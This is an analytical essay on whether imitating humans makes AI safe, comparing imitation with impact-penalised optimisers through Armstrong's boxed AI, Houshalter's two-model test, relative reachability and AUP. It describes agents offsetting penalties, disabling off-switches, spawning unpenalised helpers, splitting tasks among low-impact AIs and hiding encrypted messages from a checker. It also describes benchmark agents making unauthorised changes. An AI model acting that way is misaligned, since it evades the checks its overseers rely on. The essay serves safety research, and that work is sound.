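# Whether imitating humans is safe because of a restricted repertoire or because of bounded optimisation pressure

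## The question and where it came from

Imitation is one of the simplest proposals for making a capable AI system safe. The designer trains the system to output what a human would output in the same situation, rather than giving it a goal and letting it search for the best way to reach it. The people who proposed this expected an imitator to be less dangerous than a goal-seeking system, even one penalised for disturbing the world around it. That seems reasonable, but it is less clear why it should be true. The imitator may be safe because it draws on the narrow set of actions people take, which excludes most catastrophic ones. Or the set may matter little, and the imitator may be safe because it never searches for a high-scoring action any harder than a person does.

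### Two designs for the same job

Suppose a shop that sells and repairs bicycles has eight employees and flat sales, and its owner asks an AI assistant to raise revenue.

One way to build the assistant is as an impact-penalised optimiser, which picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A}\,[\,U(a) - \lambda I(a)\,].$$

Here A is the set of all actions open to the assistant, U(a) is the revenue it predicts from action a, I(a) is some measure of side effects (researchers have proposed several formulas, which capture different effects), and λ is the revenue deducted for each unit of side effect. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, aim to build low impact into a powerful AI so that it does not modify the world extensively, even if its goal is simple or dangerous. Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate the same aim with finding a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing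 anything drastic", and warn that naive attempts to formalise it usually reward behaviour nobody intended.

In an invented example, emails to lapsed customers bring in 20,000 a year at one unit of side effect, and a batch of fake reviews brings in 60,000 at five units. With λ at 5,000, the emails score 15,000 and the reviews score 35,000, so the assistant buys the reviews. With λ at 12,000, the scores are 8,000 and 0, so it sends the emails. But the assistant maximises over all of A, so if a third plan that the owner has never imagined combines high predicted revenue with low measured side effects, the assistant will choose it at either setting.

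An imitator works differently. It samples

$$a \sim H(\cdot \mid s),$$

where s is the situation and H is the base distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the imitated human would produce each output. (In practice the designer only ever has a learned model of H.) Suppose that of a thousand competent managers facing this shop, 300 would email lapsed customers, 250 would raise the price of a service, and two would buy fake reviews. A perfect imitator then buys fake reviews in two runs out of a thousand, however much they would earn. U appears nowhere in the rule. The managers were trying to raise revenue, of course, and the results of their trying are already in H, but the imitator adds no trying of its own.

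A system's repertoire is the set of actions it would produce with more than some small probability. The threshold is needed because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability. A narrow output channel does not imply a narrow repertoire, since a system that can only produce text can still take an enormous range of actions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue that most oracles, AIs whose only actions are answers to questions, would still have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of those answers.

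The repertoire can also consist of trajectories, or whole sequences of actions, which changes which behaviour counts as human. Opening a supplier account, changing a price and sending an invoice are all ordinary steps, but an assistant that takes four thousand such steps overnight may have done something no manager has ever done.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outputs for scoring well on some objective. It differs from computing power. An imitator may use a great deal of computation to predict a person accurately while applying no optimisation pressure towards an objective such as revenue.

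### Armstrong's box and Christiano's reply

Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at imitation by considering an impact penalty. In *The AI, the best human advisor* he imagined a boxed AI alongside a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. The AI may send one message and then turns itself off. If it sends nothing, the emulation sends a message instead. The impact penalty depends on whether some far more powerful future AI could work out that the boxed AI had ever run. Under that penalty alone, the AI's best policy is to copy the emulation as exactly as it can, so its owners might as well have used the emulation.

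To get something better, Armstrong proposed excluding one piece of evidence from the penalty. Suppose the owners want to make ten million dollars within a year. The emulation, with three subjective weeks to think, has a 0.1% chance of giving advice that good, while the AI is almost certain to manage it. If the owners follow the advice and get rich, the odds favour the AI having been on by a factor of roughly a thousand. Armstrong calculates the penalty on the assumption that the owners did get rich, so this evidence no longer counts. The AI then has to find a message that would make them rich and that the emulation had at least a 0.01% chance of sending.

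Armstrong argued that the content of the messages would make this safe, because a sensible person is almost certain not to come up with a scheme that destroys the universe, so a message that could pass for that person's will not contain one. One commenter liked the proposal for a different reason, that it caps the AI's "optimizing power" at that of a very lucky and intelligent human. Another said that lowering the probability threshold to allow less probable messages makes the advice more effective, but also raises the chance of a plan that causes a market crash and makes the AI's owners rich from it. I think the second commenter had noticed something that Armstrong's argument passes over.

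A message that someone would send once in ten thousand tries is still a human message, yet it takes strong selection to find it.

Armstrong (2015) dropped the emulation in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* on 9 October 2015. The emulation had served only to make the output credible as the work of something other than the AI, and Armstrong pointed out that a chatbot with a large corpus of human responses could do the same for short outputs. The AI would then behave as the "luckiest chatbot". Some questions would allow an even cruder stand-in. For example, if the question is which of a thousand stocks will rise most, the stand-in is a program that picks one at random, and the base rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. Alternatively, internet users could submit answers and the AI could choose the best.

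Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that there was a more natural way to set this up. Let the AI produce an output, let a human produce one (perhaps only rarely), and train the AI until an evaluator cannot tell the two apart. Armstrong's version asked for much more, since it required the entire resulting states of the universe to be indistinguishable. As far as Christiano could see, the extra machinery served only to stop the AI from having side effects by routes other than its output, and he was not optimistic about it. He thought anyone who wanted that protection could get it more directly:

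- In 1% of cases, nobody runs the AI.
- In 1%, the operators run it and shred its output.
- In 1%, the AI and a human both produce an output, the evaluator sees the AI's, and the operators shred both.
- In 1%, they do the same but show the evaluator the human's.
- In the remaining 96%, they use the AI's output as intended.

One penalty covers the side effects of running the AI at all, and depends on how well a hypothetical observer could distinguish the first two cases. A second covers the output, and depends on how well the evaluator could distinguish the next two. Nobody has to put a human in a box, and the questions no longer have to be multiple choice. In the only other reply, Ryan Carey still thought that multiple choice with human-suggested options was the most obvious way to avoid unhumanlike behaviour.

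Christiano's target, human output and nothing more, became the standard definition. In *Imitation-based agent*, Yudkowsky (2016) credits him with the idea and describes an AI whose central loop is to match what a reference human would do as closely as possible. Yudkowsky hoped this might remove behaviours that both come from pursuing goals and are clearly ones the reference human would not exhibit. He did not separate these two conditions, though the first concerns how the system chooses its behaviour and the second concerns which behaviour it chooses.

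### Houshalter's two-model test

In 2016 Houshalter, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reached much the same conclusion by a different argument. *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* begins with Houshalter's earlier idea of making an AI use as little computing power as a task needs, so that it does not over-optimise. Houshalter gives up that idea in the post because a superintelligent system might still have extraordinary abilities with little computing power. In Houshalter's view, the trouble comes from the AI behaving unlike a human, which need not involve more computation.

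The replacement uses two models. The first has to produce a solution that looks like a human's and has a better than 50% chance of acceptance, but it gets no credit for raising that chance further. The second estimates how likely it is that a human produced the solution, given that the solution is correct, so that success on a hard problem is not by itself evidence that the first model produced it. The second model has more computing power than the first, which is meant to make it hard to fool. Houshalter noted the resemblance to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

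A long comment under the post argues that half of this is redundant. Its writer is almost certainly Christiano, since he claims as his own the essays on AI control that another participant had linked. He pointed out that if the second model compares the output with successful human solutions, the first model must already succeed to pass, so a separate goal of solving the problem adds only potentially problematic optimisation pressure. He added that where humans succeed often enough to learn from, a designer can train on their successes. He treated Houshalter's extra requirement as equivalent to quantilization (Jessica Taylor's proposal to sample from the best-scoring part of a base distribution) and preferred to do without it. His larger, practical worry was that AI systems do tasks in inhuman ways, so imitating a person may be harder than doing the task.

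The test could also miss an encrypted message that the first model hides in the low-order bits of an image, where it looks like noise to anyone without the key. Houshalter thought this very unlikely in practice. But, as noted in another comment, whoever alters a distribution needs only one way to do it, while whoever checks it has to consider every way. Giving the second model more computing power may not overcome this disadvantage.

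### Both explanations in one discussion

The post's reason for expecting safety is that pretending to be human limits the AI's ability to do sneaky things, "since humans don't do those things". This argument relies on humans' restricted repertoire. Houshalter illustrated the test with chimpanzees. A human judge deciding whether a chimp made a certain tool will reject a steel spear, or a stone spear neatly tied with cord, but will accept a slightly sharpened stick. The judge only needs to know what chimps make, not how the maker searched for the design.

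Further down, someone objects that the imitated human might be a tyrant, and the reply gives a different argument for safety: "The point is the human isn't superintelligent." An AI imitating such a person could not hack a brain or invent a more powerful AI, and "would have to solve the problem the hard way". The reply is evidently by Houshalter, since another participant names Houshalter as the person defending this position. On this argument, imitation is safe because the imitated person is limited in how well they can search for a way to get what they want, whatever that may be.

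The discussion also argues, correctly, that a chess master who plays indistinguishably from a regular player will not win many games. This analogy shows how easily the two arguments can be confused. The master and the regular player have the same legal moves, and a weaker player might make most of the master's individual moves on a good day. The master differs by choosing strong moves again and again, which over a whole game produces a sequence that the weaker player would almost never produce. The weaker player's results will therefore be put down to limited search by somebody who looks at single moves, but can be put down to a limited repertoire if one looks at whole games.

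### What each explanation claims

On the repertoire explanation, an imitator is safe because disastrous trajectories have negligible probability under H. People do not think of them, cannot carry them out, or would not do so. If this explanation is right, a designer can search hard among the remaining outputs because none of them is disastrous. Armstrong's example of a thousand stocks is close to a pure case, because an AI that picks the best of them with superhuman skill can still only name a stock.

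According to the pressure explanation, an imitator may well be able to produce harmful outputs, but they are rare because it produces them only as often as the human would, and nothing in the system makes them more common. If this explanation is correct, a designer can allow unfamiliar actions at modest risk, as long as nothing selects among them for a high score.

Both explanations assume that the human behaves tolerably in the situation at hand. A commenter in the later LessWrong discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, who lists Houshalter's post among related work, doubts that humans do so in extreme or unusual circumstances. If they don't, a faithful imitator wouldn't either.

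Which explanation is right matters in practice when somebody wants more from the system than a typical human's output and has to decide which limit to relax. It makes no practical difference for an exact imitator that nobody modifies.

Suppose the designer of the bicycle shop's assistant believes that imitation is safe because the repertoire is restricted. The designer has the imitator write 1,000 plans, each of which a human manager might propose, and has a program carry out the one with the highest predicted revenue. Under the invented figures above, two managers in a thousand would buy fake reviews, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 plans involves fake reviews is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. If such plans score highest, the assistant commits fraud in about 86% of runs, compared with 0.2% for the plain imitator, even though the repertoire is the same.

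A designer who believes that imitation is safe because optimisation pressure is bounded makes the opposite mistake. The designer draws only one sample and never ranks plans by revenue, but adds logs from automated pricing programs to the managers' records to give the assistant more examples. One night the assistant reprices the entire stock every few seconds, as those programs do, and sells forty bicycles below cost before anyone wakes up. The system did not select this action for its score, but no manager had worked that way, and the shop had no safeguards against it.

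## How an impact-penalised optimiser searches, and what its penalty misses

In the bicycle shop example, the optimiser subtracted a penalty for side effects from its predicted revenue, and the example gave the number of units of side effects each plan would cause. A real designer has to compute that number, and much of the research on impact penalties is about how to compute it.

### Computing the penalty

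Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

The agent takes action a_t in state s_t and earns the task reward r. For the penalty, the designer chooses a baseline state s′, usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. A deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state and this baseline. The designer multiplies the distance by β, which plays the same role as λ in the shop example, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

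An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase in its path. A rule against all irreversible changes would forbid both making the omelette and breaking the vase. With a subtracted penalty and a well-chosen β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved, but the omelette is still worth making.

Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier used the same kind of subtraction, with a scaling factor μ. They capped the task score but not the penalty, so that no success at the task can outweigh unlimited impact. Their baseline is the world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. One of their measures describes the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the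 probability of any combination of values. They hoped an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables.

A designer could set μ high enough that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this was safe, because the AI might stay idle through a million small reductions and then, at the next one, skip the useful range and become dangerous. There might also be no useful range, because news that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or the development of AI. The AI would then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

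### Reachability and the choice of baseline

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind wanted a measure that they could run in a learning agent. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount of at most 1. With a discount of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach again has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states, compared with the baseline:

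$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

Some earlier methods penalised an agent only if it could no longer return to the baseline. They penalised breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, because either makes a return impossible. The researchers tested this in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square, with a box in the agent's way. Every way of moving the box was irreversible, so the agent received the same penalty for each and took the shortest route, which wedged the box permanently in a corner. Relative reachability penalises that route more, because a cornered box rules out more future positions.

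The choice of baseline caused less obvious problems. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent incurs a penalty for the irreversible change that occurs when the person eats, so it takes the dish off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase in that world is broken, and the agent is penalised at every later step because the real vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

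On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the bad one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi level and 0.98 on the vase level. The agent scored 0 on the sushi level with the relative reachability penalty and the starting-state baseline, and 0 on the vase level with the discounted version of that penalty and the inaction baseline. These penalties led to harms that the agent mostly avoided when it had only the task reward.

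A stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by comparing the present state with the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is then penalised for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact right after that action, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken in the baseline too. The agent therefore simulates the future with and without its last action, assuming it does nothing more, and compares the two.

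Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline performed well on all three levels, averaged over 20 random seeds. But the researchers picked β separately for each level from eight candidate values, using a hidden score of what the designers really wanted, and nobody has such a score for a real deployment.

They also describe a failure that remains. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task. The default could instead be what a human would do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. A penalty based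 on that reference would need a model of the human, as an imitator does. The stepwise baseline is still used, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner and his colleagues measured something broader than reachability, namely the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In attainable utility preservation, or AUP, the reward is

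$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{no-op})\big|.$$

R(s,a) is now the task reward, and there are N auxiliary goals. Q_i(s,a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The no-op is the action of doing nothing.

Suppose the bicycle shop's assistant has three auxiliary goals: repairing bicycles, selling children's bicycles and renting out the premises. If it does nothing, it could achieve 10, 8 and 6 on them. Selling all the workshop tools would earn a task reward of 12 but reduce the repair value from 10 to 2, a change of 8. Emailing lapsed customers would earn 7 and raise the second value from 8 to 9, a change of 1. The penalty is λ times the average change across the three goals, so with λ at 3 it is 8 for selling the tools and 1 for the emails. The totals are 4 and 6,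 and the assistant sends the emails. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which is why the emails are penalised at all. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) defends penalising gains with the example of an agent that disables its own off-switch. Doing so makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

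The designer does not need to know which auxiliary goals matter, because an action such as breaking a factory machine interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer failed to write down. Turner therefore generated the auxiliary goals at random. He tested AUP on five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. With 30 random goals and a perfect model of the next nine steps, the AUP agent achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. A version that could not look ahead disabled its off-switch, and a version whose baseline was a world in which it had never acted put the vase back on the belt.

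In these gridworlds, Turner divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals instead of by N. He suggests lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, a procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein distrusted. A usable range existed here. The agent never finished the task by reaching its goal when λ was above 1, but the default of 0.67 worked.

Turner and his colleagues then tested AUP on SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward does not protect the fragile green patterns nearby, and the side-effect score measures how far these end up from where they would have been without the agent. Instead of 30 random goals, the researchers used one, the output of a small network trained to compress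 the agent's view into a single number. For each task, they generally averaged results over four sets of eight levels, with five random seeds per set. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm, PPO, trained on the task reward alone.

| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
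| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

These reductions are real but unstable. In a separate test of settings on the easiest task, the default AUP agent kept 98% of PPO's reward but caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 27.8%. A large enough λ stopped the agent from moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, which surprised Turner because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The researchers also scored the agents on their training levels.

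With a cruder penalty on every change from the initial state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on two of the tasks, but it usually earned no reward when new cells kept appearing.

### Side effects of language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require observable states. An agent with access to a company's email acts in a world that nobody can observe completely.

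*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids this difficulty by replacing the baseline with a list of the changes the user authorised. Its benchmark contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In a typical trap, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject, so the agent should ask which one the user means. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded), agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

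Of the successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but that includes ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. A policy of asking for confirmation, tested on 115 tasks with three models, cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% and lowered the task success rate by 13–17 percentage points.

An explicit penalty had a similar drawback in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. With a penalty on harmful favours, the share of favours that did harm in the trap cases fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate at which agents did favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

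A hurried human assistant might make the same kinds of errors as the models in the office benchmark. None of the 11 models was optimising against the authorisation list, so the 15.2% is a rate of ordinary carelessness and overreach. A strong optimiser poses a different problem for a penalty.

### What a strong search does to a penalty

Let h(a) be the side effects of action a that the designer actually cares about, and let e(a) be the part that the measure fails to count, so that I(a) = h(a) − e(a). The optimiser's score is then

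$$U(a) - \lambda I(a) = [\,U(a) - \lambda h(a)\,] + \lambda e(a).$$

The designer wanted to maximise the expression in brackets, but the optimiser maximises that expression plus λ for every unit of uncounted harm. Raising λ does not remove the problem, because it increases the reward for uncounted harm along with the deterrent.

In the shop example with λ at 12,000, suppose a million plans are available. Of these, 10,000 would each bring in 60,000 and cause five units of real harm. The measure counts the harm correctly for all but ten of them, which it records at one unit each. The correctly measured harmful plans score 0, the emails score 8,000, and the ten mismeasured plans score 48,000 each. If nothing else scores as high, an optimiser that examines the full set picks one of those ten every time. The measure is right about 99.9% of these harmful plans, but this accuracy gives no protection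 because the optimiser picks the highest-scoring plan, and the errors give the mismeasured plans the highest scores.

Armstrong and Levinstein foresaw that an AI powerful enough to take control of the world could set the air pressure in Dhaka and all their other variables to whatever values it liked. Their variables therefore have to stop the AI before it takes control, and Armstrong and Levinstein accepted that it might think of a loophole that its designers had not.

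*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also attributes the danger to competence. It studies agents that optimise an imperfect objective defined over outcomes, and proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophe while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid will probably not even get a proposed change accepted if it acts at random. The paper concludes that a designer with a fixed objective of this kind has to limit the agent's capability, and that the right limit still gives valuable results. The theory covers rewards that depend on outcomes alone. AUP also depends on how the chosen action compares with doing nothing, so the proof may not carry over directly, though the mechanism is the same.

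In the gridworld and SafeLife experiments, the agents learned by trial and error on closed boards where researchers already knew what the harm would look like. The results are decent evidence that a penalty can push learning away from common kinds of damage, but weak evidence about an optimiser that can search through plans its designers have never considered.

### Handing the work to a second agent

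Suppose a penalised agent spends one step starting a second program, which pursues the task with no penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, the designer compares each later step with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. The second program runs in both cases, so its effects cancel out, and only the step that started it can be penalised for them.

The size of that penalty depends on how many future steps the comparison covers. Turner's gridworld agents looked nine steps ahead, so a helper that stayed inactive for ten steps would have escaped the penalty. The formula of Krakovna and colleagues covers all later steps, which closes the gap in principle, but only if the agent can predict what the helper will do. The formula also discounts effects in the distant future.

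AUP can also miss what a helper does, because its auxiliary values measure what the first agent can achieve. If the helper would take orders from the first agent, the first agent has become more powerful, and AUP penalises that. But a helper might transform the world and leave the first agent exactly as able to pursue its auxiliary goals as if it had done nothing, in which case the penalty is zero. Turner acknowledges that an agent may have distant effects that do not appear in its auxiliary values, and writes that his thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

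With Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, everything the helper does is a consequence of switching on the first AI, so it counts as impact if the chosen variables register it. But they also deliberately use several AIs to get around their own penalty. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI computes the horizontal aim and another computes the vertical aim, each on the assumption that the other is off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each AI counts as having low impact, but their combined outputs aim the laser correctly and deflect the asteroid.

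They recognised that a series of low-impact AIs could together do great harm. Their remedy was to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they called this a patch. They pointed out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that avoiding interference, offsetting and insensitivity to magnitude is a bare minimum, and that there may be other bad incentives they have not considered.

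### Useful plans that no human would make

Despite these gaps, an impact penalty allows solutions that imitation excludes. A designer can reward an agent for curing a disease without knowing how to cure it, and the agent may find a treatment that no researcher would have proposed. If the treatment has few measured side effects, it incurs little penalty, however unusual it is. An exact imitator would propose that treatment only as often as the person it imitates, which may be never.

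Krakovna and colleagues also doubted that human guidance, including demonstrations, would teach an agent a general habit of avoiding side effects. They expected success to depend on how varied the demonstrations were and how well the agent generalised from them, and thought a built-in penalty would be more reliable. An imitator trained on shopkeepers, for instance, may have seen few demonstrations of what to leave alone in a hospital.

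An optimiser that is free to find unfamiliar cures can also find unfamiliar disasters. In the shop example, it is hard to say which part of the design is at fault, because the failure requires both a mismeasured plan in the set and a search strong enough to find it. If the designer removes the ten mismeasured plans, the optimiser will still send the emails, however hard it searches. If the designer leaves them in but has the optimiser choose the best of 100 plans drawn at random from the million, the chance that any of the ten is among them is about 0.1%.

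How much search an optimiser needs to exploit a flaw in its penalty depends on how easy the flaw is to reach. The agent that put the vase back on the conveyor belt was a simple learner with only a few actions, all of them ordinary. It combined them into an odd sequence because the penalty favoured that sequence.

Unlike the penalised optimiser, an imitator of a competent manager would rarely or never produce any of the ten plans, and it does not rank plans by revenue minus a penalty. If the imitator behaves well where the optimiser commits fraud, the designer cannot tell from that comparison alone which of the two differences was responsible.

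## The restricted repertoire as the explanation

If an imitator behaves well because its repertoire is restricted, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Catastrophic acts lie outside what humans do.
2. A good imitator stays inside what humans do.
3. Therefore even a strong selector, choosing only among things humans do, will find nothing catastrophic.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a clear argument for the two premises. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation on both counts. Their argument is about what a plain imitator does, so it supports the premises but does not establish the conclusion about strong selectors.

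The historical fact is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some people have wanted to rule the world, and they failed at least partly because they never found a plan that worked. Human search is limited, so a selector stronger than any person might find one. Extinction is a better case for the argument, since hardly anyone wants it. But people have started wars and carried out massacres, so the human repertoire already includes catastrophes short of extinction.

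### Three meanings of "repertoire"

Whether the argument works depends on which acts count as things humans do. On the loosest reading, the repertoire contains every output with a non-zero probability under H, the base distribution. This excludes almost nothing. Suppose that one person in a million, when asked for a business plan, hits 200 keys at random on a keyboard with 100 keys. Every string of 200 characters then has a probability of at least

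$$10^{-6} \times 100^{-200} = 10^{-406}.$$

That probability is above zero for every string, including any harmful program short enough to fit. A selector that is allowed to choose any of these strings searches nearly the same set as the impact-penalised optimiser. On this reading, an imitator will almost certainly stay inside the repertoire, but the repertoire includes many catastrophic outputs.

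On a stricter reading, the repertoire contains only outputs whose probability is at least some threshold p. Since probabilities add up to 1, it contains at most 1/p outputs. With the threshold of 0.01% that Armstrong used for messages from his emulation, that is at most 10,000, and a patient person could read them all. This reading works well for short answers such as the name of a stock.

A probability threshold works badly for individual trajectories. If a manager has ten equally likely options at each of 50 steps, each trajectory has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and the threshold excludes ordinary plans along with disastrous ones. The designer has to group trajectories into kinds, such as "emails lapsed customers", and apply the threshold to each kind. But a kind broad enough to qualify can contain bad members. Some emails to lapsed customers promise refunds that the shop will never pay, and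 a selector that ranks emails by revenue may well choose those.

The threshold also has to exclude any output that would be intolerable if it became routine, because a strong selector can turn a rare output into the usual one. A threshold of 1% excludes buying fake reviews, which two managers in a thousand would do, but it also excludes every good idea that fewer than ten in a thousand would have.

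On a third reading, a trajectory belongs to the repertoire if each step has a reasonable probability given the steps before it. A designer can check this while the system runs, and long plans can pass the test. But steps that each look human can add up to a plan that no human would carry out.

The argument is most likely to succeed if the threshold applies to whole kinds of trajectory, but that version also depends most on someone choosing the kinds well.

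### What a learner cannot rule out

The repertoire discussed so far is the human's own. But the designer has only a model learned from records of human behaviour, and the model's repertoire may be different.

Some of the concern about this difference involves hidden goals. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction, most of which involve a component inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour. In one argument, which they trace to Yudkowsky, the component directs the imitator's attention and has the goal of making accurate predictions. It could predict better with all the world's resources, so it tries to seize them.

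Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component has only ever affected the computation it belongs to. A model in which its choices affect nothing else explains everything it has experienced and is simpler than one in which they affect the outside world, so the component would be unlikely to give the second model much weight. This is a reasonable argument against that scenario, but an imitator can also act outside the human range through ordinary inaccuracy, without any hidden goal.

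Suppose the records of 1,000 managers show none buying fake reviews. If the true rate is two in a thousand, there is still about a 14% chance of finding no cases in a sample of this size, so the learner has no good reason to conclude that managers never buy them. The usual training method also discourages that conclusion, because the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the human did. If the model gives an act zero probability and a human ever performs it, the loss is infinite.

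The learner therefore has to leave some probability on acts it has never seen. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of an act occurring and one of it not occurring, gives fake reviews a probability of 1 in 1,002. It gives the same probability to any other act missing from the records, including one that no manager would perform. A better model will assign less probability to acts that resemble nothing in its data. But it then relies on its own generalisation about what humans are like, which the records cannot confirm for acts they do not contain.

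A plain imitator will rarely produce these leftover outputs, but a strong selector will pick them out whenever they score highest.

### Compounding error

An imitator's mistakes also change which situations it meets next. The simplest way to train an imitator is behavioural cloning, in which the designer records a human's actions in a set of situations and trains a model to predict them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this treats the situations as if they came from a fixed source. But once the imitator is acting, its own actions determine which situations it meets.

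Suppose it chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations that the human gets into. Over T steps, the chance that it ever makes a first mistake is at most Tε. After that mistake it may be somewhere the human never went, with no demonstrations to guide it, and it may get every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to T. Multiplying the two gives a worst case of about

$$T \cdot T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon.$$

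With an error rate of one in a thousand, an imitator would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a task of 100 steps if no mistake led to others, but the bound allows 10. For a task of 1,000 steps it allows 1,000, so it no longer rules out an imitator that is wrong at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the bound's growth with the square of the task's length to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

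Ross and Bagnell also showed that this relationship is the best possible for behavioural cloning when only the error rate per step is known. But *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that their derivation does not include the amount of training data. In the example that attains the quadratic bound, a learner that has watched a single demonstration makes no mistakes.

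More recent theory, from 2024 onwards, therefore counts errors over whole demonstrations. A simple case shows why this can remove the squared dependence on task length. Suppose the human always acts the same way in the same situation, following one of a million candidate rules, and the learner picks any rule that agrees with all of 2,000 demonstrations. A rule that departs from the human somewhere in more than 1% of trajectories has a probability below 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, of agreeing with all 2,000. The chance that any of the million rules is such a rule and still agrees with every demonstration is at most about 0.2%. This bound is the same however many steps each demonstration has.

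This depends on the human's rule being among the candidates, and on the number of candidates not growing with the length of the task. If the human may follow a separate rule at every step, the candidates multiply with each step and the length matters again. A departure from the human's behaviour can still do more harm in a longer task, because the imitator has more time to do damage afterwards.

The newer analysis gives more reason to think an imitator can handle long tasks. It is less reassuring about catastrophes, because it limits how often the imitator departs from the human but not what happens when it does. In the example, reducing the departure rate from 1% to one in a billion would require about 20 billion demonstrations.

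### An imitator that asks for help

A designer can try to enforce the boundary of the human repertoire rather than hope that a learned model stays inside it. The crudest way is to restrict the output to a list of behaviours that people have proposed. In a comment under Armstrong's post on chatbots, Ryan Carey suggested that an AI could search the whole space of solutions and then pick the nearest behaviour on such a list. The output would be on the list however strong the search was. But people have to supply a list for every question, and nobody can do that for a task with thousands of steps.

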